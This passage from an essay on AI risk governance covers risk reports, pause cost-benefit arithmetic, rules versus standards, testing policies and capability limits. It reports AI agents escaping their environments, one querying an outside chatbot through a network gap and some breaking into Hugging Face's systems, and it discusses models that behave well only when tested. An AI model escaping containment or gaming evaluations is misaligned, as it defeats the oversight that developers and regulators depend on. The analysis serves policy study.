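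METR reviewed that part in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

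How long a conclusion that a model is safe will last depends on the reasons for it. Good safeguards that contain one model might also contain the next, but if a model is safe only because it can't do much damage, every improvement in its abilities weakens the conclusion.

Finding a low risk provides little evidence that the risk is low if the same method would have missed a higher one. Suppose that Anthropic would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought both were equally likely should be only about 54% confident that the risk is low after reading such a report.

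None of this proves that Anthropic's commercial interests distorted the report, and METR reached the same overall conclusion. Still, outsiders have reason to check an answer that suits the company.

People who want to slow AI down have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey of national security experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The funding is a reason to examine the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions, but not to dismiss the result.

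Interested parties can influence general rules too. A company that profits from a default of letting AI proceed will lobby for that default, and nobody will have a document like the 186-page one METR had to review, in which to find the company's mistakes.

### Why simple rules can predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a deeper criticism. He argues that a simple rule can beat a detailed analysis even if the analysts are honest and competent, because detail makes an estimate more sensitive to accidents in the data. Apart from noise that nobody can predict, the average squared error of a forecasting method has two parts:

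expected error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a method's forecasts are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they would change if the analysts had collected a different sample. A rule of thumb uses little of the available information, which can make it biased but keeps its variance low. A detailed model has less bias, but it has many quantities to estimate and may fit coincidences in the sample rather than real patterns.

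| Method | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Detailed model, 10 past cases | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Detailed model, 40 past cases | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten past cases, people should use the rule even though they know it is biased, but with forty they should use the model. The two are equally good with 16.

Investment is a good test of whether detailed analysis beats a simple rule. In theory, an investor should estimate the return and risk of every asset and calculate the best combination. A much simpler rule is to put the same amount into each. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of data and found that none was consistently better. It calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of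 data to outperform equal amounts. That is 250 years of relevant records, which investors rarely have.

*In Defense of Optimization* (2010), by Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, argues that the usual tests of portfolio optimization used absurd inputs, extrapolated from a few years of returns. With longer records, or simply plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios did better than equally weighted ones. So the advantage of the simple rule of equal weighting depends partly on how badly people use the data in more complex methods, and sensible judgement can improve a detailed analysis.

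Banking regulation is closer to AI because regulators care about rare and expensive failures. In the 2014 Bank of England paper *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, David Aikman, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested how well different indicators would have identified the large banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. A leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, often did better than the more elaborate measure that adjusts for each asset's risk. A short series of yes-or-no questions did about as well as a statistical model that used more information.

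The researchers compared the indicators knowing that the crisis had happened, and one crisis is a small sample. But they had data on many banks, both failed and surviving, so they could at least see which indicators separated the two groups.

The comparison doesn't extend to an AI catastrophe, because nobody can count how often "let technology proceed" or "wait for proof of safety" has been right about superintelligence. Ignoring information does make either rule more stable, but a stable rule is no use if it is badly biased, and measuring the bias would require past cases. The two rules also lead to opposite decisions, so a general preference for simplicity is no reason to choose one over the other. Anyone who wanted to apply the equal-split rule to AI would also have to specify what corresponds to the 25 assets.

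Squared error is also a poor measure here, because a rule for AI with a small average error could still lead to a single mistake that causes extinction.

Gigerenzer's reasoning applies to parts of the problem where past outcomes have been recorded. A regulator could check how often laboratories' safety tests have missed faults that users later found, and whether a simple indicator would have predicted the misses. His reasoning is also a good argument against cost-benefit models of AI with a dozen unmeasured inputs. But that is a reason to use a simpler calculation, and doesn't show that people should stop calculating.

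### Making do with poor estimates

Break-even analysis is one such simple calculation. Nobody knows how much a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, so the analyst works out how much it would have to lower the risk to justify its costs. People can then argue about whether a reduction that large is plausible.

Take a worldwide pause that delays advanced AI by a year. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose, as a guess, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that the delay costs 6.2 million lives. A catastrophe on the expert panel's definition would kill at least a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 830 million. Counting lives alone, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

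6.2 million ÷ 830 million = 0.75 percentage points.

The table varies the two assumptions.

| Share of yearly deaths that AI would prevent | Reduction needed if a catastrophe kills 10% of people | Reduction needed if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.075 points | 0.0075 points |
| 10% | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| 50% | 3.7 points | 0.37 points |

Given the middle row, someone who accepts the panel's 10% risk of the smaller catastrophe under rapid progress has to believe that a year's pause would remove about a thirteenth of that risk to support the pause. Someone who puts the risk at 2% has to believe the pause would remove more than a third of it. If the risk is below 0.75%, no pause could remove enough, so a person that optimistic about AI can reject the pause without knowing anything about the pace of safety research.

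The reduction must be net, so if the pause added 0.5 points of risk by helping a careless rival, it would need to remove 1.25 points elsewhere. The calculation leaves out the wealth that people would forgo, which would raise the threshold, and the interests of future generations, which would lower it. The share of deaths that AI would prevent is also uncertain, as the large differences between the rows show.

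The national security experts also compared two quantities, the risk and the level of risk they would tolerate. But their comparison is less useful for deciding whether to pause, because a pause might not reduce an intolerable risk.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. Analysts usually change one input at a time, which can mislead when inputs move together. In the example, raising the risk from 2% to 10% makes the pause much easier to justify. But the rapid progress that brings the higher risk would probably bring better medicine too. If AI would prevent 1% of deaths in the slow world and 50% in the rapid one, the pause has to remove about 4% of the risk in the slow world to be justified, and about 37% in the rapid one. Changing both inputs together therefore makes the pause harder to justify, not easier. It is better to vary whole scenarios,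 as long as the analyst explains which inputs belong together and why.

Neither technique detects a dishonest input or a model that leaves out something important, so outside review is also necessary. A reviewer needs access to evidence that the public doesn't see. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report came out with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR saw unredacted drafts. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on a later AI model, Claude Opus 4.6: the February original and a revision it received in March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

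Even a well-informed reviewer depends on the company for most of the evidence and can share its blind spots. Reviews also take time. METR published its October assessment about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. That delay matters because METR thought the risk was low mainly due to the models' limitations, and it had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

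## Rules fixed in advance for judging cases

The queen of the volcanic island could have avoided most of her trouble by ordering, in a quiet year, that the island be evacuated whenever the lava changed colour. The calculation that leaving is worthwhile at a 2% risk would then have been done once, not repeated while the ground was shaking. Several proposals for AI likewise settle beforehand what evidence will count, how much is enough and what will follow, so that people only have to establish the facts of each case.

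### When precision is worth its cost

Lawyers would call the queen's order a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Under the speed limit, legislators decide what is too fast before anyone drives. Under the vaguer law, which lawyers call a standard, a court decides afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to investigate the question in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because drivers, police and judges have to work out the answer each time. The rule is therefore cheaper when

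extra cost of writing the rule < number of decisions × extra cost of applying the standard.

Suppose a precise rule takes 100 days to write and 2 days to apply each time, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 20 to apply. The rule takes less time overall if it will cover more than five decisions. It therefore makes sense to use rules for decisions that come up often and leave rare ones to standards.

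AI laboratories face some decisions that suit rules and others that suit judgement. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but people didn't stop the job until about two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now has software that stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet. A rule works well here because agents take too many actions during training for anyone to check each one. The case for judgement is stronger when a laboratory decides whether to release a frontier model, because it does so only a few times a year and a rule written for the last model may not fit the next.

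Kaplow's comparison needs two adjustments for AI. First, a court that judges afterwards is no use if the accident kills everyone, so somebody has to apply the standard before the launch, as a licensing agency would. Second, it matters who does the checking, because an outside regulator can check an amount of computing power much more easily than the severity of a risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the policy OpenAI wrote for itself does not.

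### Why a government might bind itself

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives a different reason to decide early. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best today stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

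The same thing could happen to an agency that licenses AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful launch is worth 10 units and an accident does 100 units of harm. The company can cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 2% by doing safety work that costs 1 unit and is possible only during training. If the company skips the work, the agency can approve the finished model, for an expected value of 5.6 units (0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100), or refuse it and get nothing. An agency that judges each model on its merits will approve it, and the company, knowing this, skips the work.

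If the company believed that the agency would refuse, it would do the work, and the launch would be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 1, or 6.8 units. The agency that weighs costs and benefits case by case ends up worse off than the one that has committed in advance to refusing, even though it makes the best available decision every time.

Under the strict policy, the agency will also have to turn down some models worth having because the companies missed the requirement by accident. With these numbers, the strict policy is still better if that happens in less than about 18% of cases.

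The threat works only if the company believes it. A legislature can make it credible by giving the agency no power to grant exceptions. A laboratory board's promises about its own behaviour are less credible, because the board can withdraw them at its next meeting.

### Launching after passes and waiting after failures

Most of the calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* produce a launch date. Bostrom also has a model in which the best plan is a policy that specifies an action for each possible test result. In it, nobody knows how dangerous the first system capable of launch is when it comes into existence. Its risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Safety research then reduces the risk, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with risk *r* fails the test with probability *r*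 and otherwise passes.

These assumptions are enough to work out how much the tests reveal.

| Tests so far | Average risk if nobody runs tests | Risk if all were passes | Risk if all were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| 3 | 26% | 8.5% | 47% |

Suppose people are willing to launch once the risk is below 15%, an invented cutoff. Two passes in a row are enough to meet it. Without tests, people would have to wait until research had cut the risk six times, and a system that failed every test would need nine cuts. A fixed launch date can't adjust the wait in this way, because it is the same whether a system passes or fails.

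The waits also depend on the pace of research. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, progress is very fast just after AGI arrives and then slows, so the first two cuts take about seven months but the first six take about 14 years. A fixed 15% cutoff would therefore be a poor policy when the tests keep failing, since most of the remaining gain takes decades. Bostrom's best policy, which he finds numerically, accounts for the slowdown and typically leads to a launch within a year or two if the system was not very dangerous to begin with.

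The tests in the model are weak. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. The tests are better at identifying clearly terrible systems. Bostrom finds that they raise expected value in every scenario he compares, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by making it safer, but the gains look small in percentage terms.

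He adds that the people in charge must be "willing and able" to let the results change what they do. This condition matters more than the quality of the tests. A company that launches after the first test whatever the result takes an average risk of 40%, the same as if it had not tested, while one that launches only after a pass takes a risk of 24%.

Companies can also defeat a test without openly ignoring it. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of failing a test. If its developers may run the test three times and report only the best result, its chance of passing rises from 20% to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). And if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well during it, a pass is very little evidence of safety. So a testing policy also needs rules for how tests are run, including who runs them and whether every result counts.

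### What the companies have committed to

Nobody outside the AI labs applies a policy like Bostrom's yet. The table compares two company arrangements with a proposed agreement between labs and a bill in Congress.

| Arrangement | Default | Who has the burden of proof | What overrides the default | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged reviews | A model stays at its current stage | The people who want to move it on | A successful safety review | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
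| Anthropic's risk reports | Development continues | Anthropic, which has to publish its reasoning | Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is too high | Anthropic, with comments from outside reviewers |
| Common limits on AI ability | Stop at the next limit | The laboratory | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Still to be agreed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence is illegal | Supporters of legalisation | A change in the law | Congress |

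OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. To move to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because the company does not think training can yet make a model reliably well behaved. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

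An older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets capability thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field until its safeguards are good enough. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

These thresholds did not automatically trigger the pauses of 2026. In August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. Some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and there was preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. People at the company had therefore used their judgement to act before the rule clearly required it, which counts in favour of leaving them some discretion. The September pause was a response to the incident in which the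 agent reached the chatbot.

The events of August also showed how little a safety policy binds the company that wrote it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered its safety rules out of date and was rewriting them. The rewrite was probably an improvement, since OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time. But a company that can rewrite its rules when a model reaches the top threshold can also weaken them.

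OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, and they also have to worry about revenue and competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promises that OpenAI will slow or stop when the risk is unacceptable, a standard that the company for now applies to itself. The company also admits there that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory ones.

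Safety cases would raise the burden of proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are low enough. Even a rigorous one needs a reviewer with the authority to reject it. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already produce safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed. The documentation OpenAI wants before a training run continues would be a step towards them.

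Anthropic's experience shows more clearly that promises may not last. In 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version in February 2026 dropped that unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Dropping the promise may well have been right by then, just as the government is right to protect the houses once they are on the flood plain. But the competition was foreseeable in 2023, and anyone who relied on the promise then had a commitment that would last only until it became hard to keep.

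Anthropic's risk reports can give more detail than a threshold, but they go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to July 15, a gap he thinks has become long at the current pace. The reports are also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that section of the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

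Numbers don't remove the need for judgement either. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speedup was close to the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and could fall on either side depending on the analysis. When a measurement is that uncertain and that close to a threshold, whoever chooses the analysis also decides whether the threshold has been met.

A bad procedure can also go unnoticed when its decisions are good. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under the safeguards it chose, but thought the decision process was breaking down and would not reliably get the next one right. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams. This should make it harder for the company to slant a result, though Anthropic would still make the decision.

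### Limits on how well a model predicts text

The agreed limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November need some measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Pachocki under which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss can be expressed as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

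This is attractive as a rule because a laboratory can calculate the number from the model and a set of texts, without asking anyone how worried they are. The number also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. The risk caps that Gan studied are closer to what people care about, but somebody has to estimate the risk first.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's three objections: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, laboratories can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. His figures support the first objection well.

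| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 was the best predictor but only the third most capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI itself measured little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly all later progress in reasoning.

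Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much such a limit could achieve. Among 19 models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. If the most advanced models follow the same pattern, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The pattern may not hold, especially since laboratories would put more effort into everything the limit doesn't cover. Halving the pace would still be a large effect and, as Ivanov says, may even be the right amount.

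Ivanov also gives an extreme example of gaming, a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. Inspectors would catch that trick, but they might miss a laboratory making its model slightly worse at the kind of text in the test.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination is harder to game, but people have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Suppose each of three measures catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

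| Stop when | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure is over its limit | 99% | 27% |
| At least two are | 90% | 3% |
| All three are | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two looks best here, but the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Laboratories should agree on the rule before they know which models it would stop. Kaplan and Pachocki both want shared measures, so they disagree less than they seem to.

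### Flat bans and laws that expire

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would go further than any of these limits. According to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A developer who built such a system would break the law even with an excellent safety case.

That rigidity has some advantages. Developers would have no safety test to rerun and no risk estimate to understate, and they couldn't hope to wear officials down one model at a time. Someone who expects commercial pressure to weaken any trigger could reasonably prefer a ban for this reason. But the ban would treat a superintelligence with a 50% risk of catastrophe like one with a 0.01% risk, so nobody could legally get the benefits if safety research succeeded. People would also argue about the definition instead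 of the danger. Reason, for example, warned in its headline that the Act would criminalise today's AI.

Legislators can keep a strict rule revisable by giving it an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. This shifts the burden of proof from the rule's opponents, who would otherwise need a majority to repeal it, to its supporters, who need one to renew it. In a divided legislature, the side that has to pass something often loses, regardless of the evidence. The American ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

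Expiry dates can also fail in the other direction. Congress attached them to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of those provisions permanent. A sunset clause guarantees another vote, but legislators can vote without examining the evidence. An independent assessment due some months before the vote would help, and so would a requirement to publish it.

Regular review is more important for AI than for most subjects because technical limits become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months, as in the estimate Barnett cited, after three years a company can do within a fixed limit what would once have taken 16 times as much computing power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. Reviewers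 should also be able to loosen a rule that has proved unnecessary.

### Preparing before anyone knows the answer

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would put off most of these rules. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term. Meanwhile, governments would build the ability to regulate it well later by hiring experts, setting up secure testing, getting information from companies and creating flexible legal powers. They think this takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

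Their own default, which they call a rough heuristic, is that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long run. But they don't think "let the market handle it" is enough, because few people would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and an AI system with comparable military uses would also need some government oversight. They also reject the strict precautionary principle, for much the same reason as Sunstein, and they doubt that governments can write good rules for technology that doesn't exist yet. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

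Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless, because a small improvement in how the transition to advanced AI goes would be worth far more. They are much less willing to burden innovation. This distinction makes sense if preparation uses up little besides money, but a testing agency also needs experts, some of whom would otherwise be doing safety research.

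They tell people who want a treaty or a ban to support preparation anyway, since stronger measures had no realistic chance in the near future. The advice is reasonable up to a point, because an inspector who can measure a data centre's activity is useful under almost any policy. Dickinson would probably worry that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. A supporter of a pause worries instead that preparation will become a substitute for action.

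Winter and Bullock want the government to be able to act if it "becomes clear" that regulation is necessary. But people who put the risk at 2% and at 50% will not find it clear at the same time, and the companies with the most to lose from regulation will have much of the evidence. Congress could reduce this problem by writing down some triggers when it funds the agency. For example, an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face could automatically halt the laboratory's largest training run until an outside investigator reports. The agency could use its judgement for dangers that nobody foresaw.
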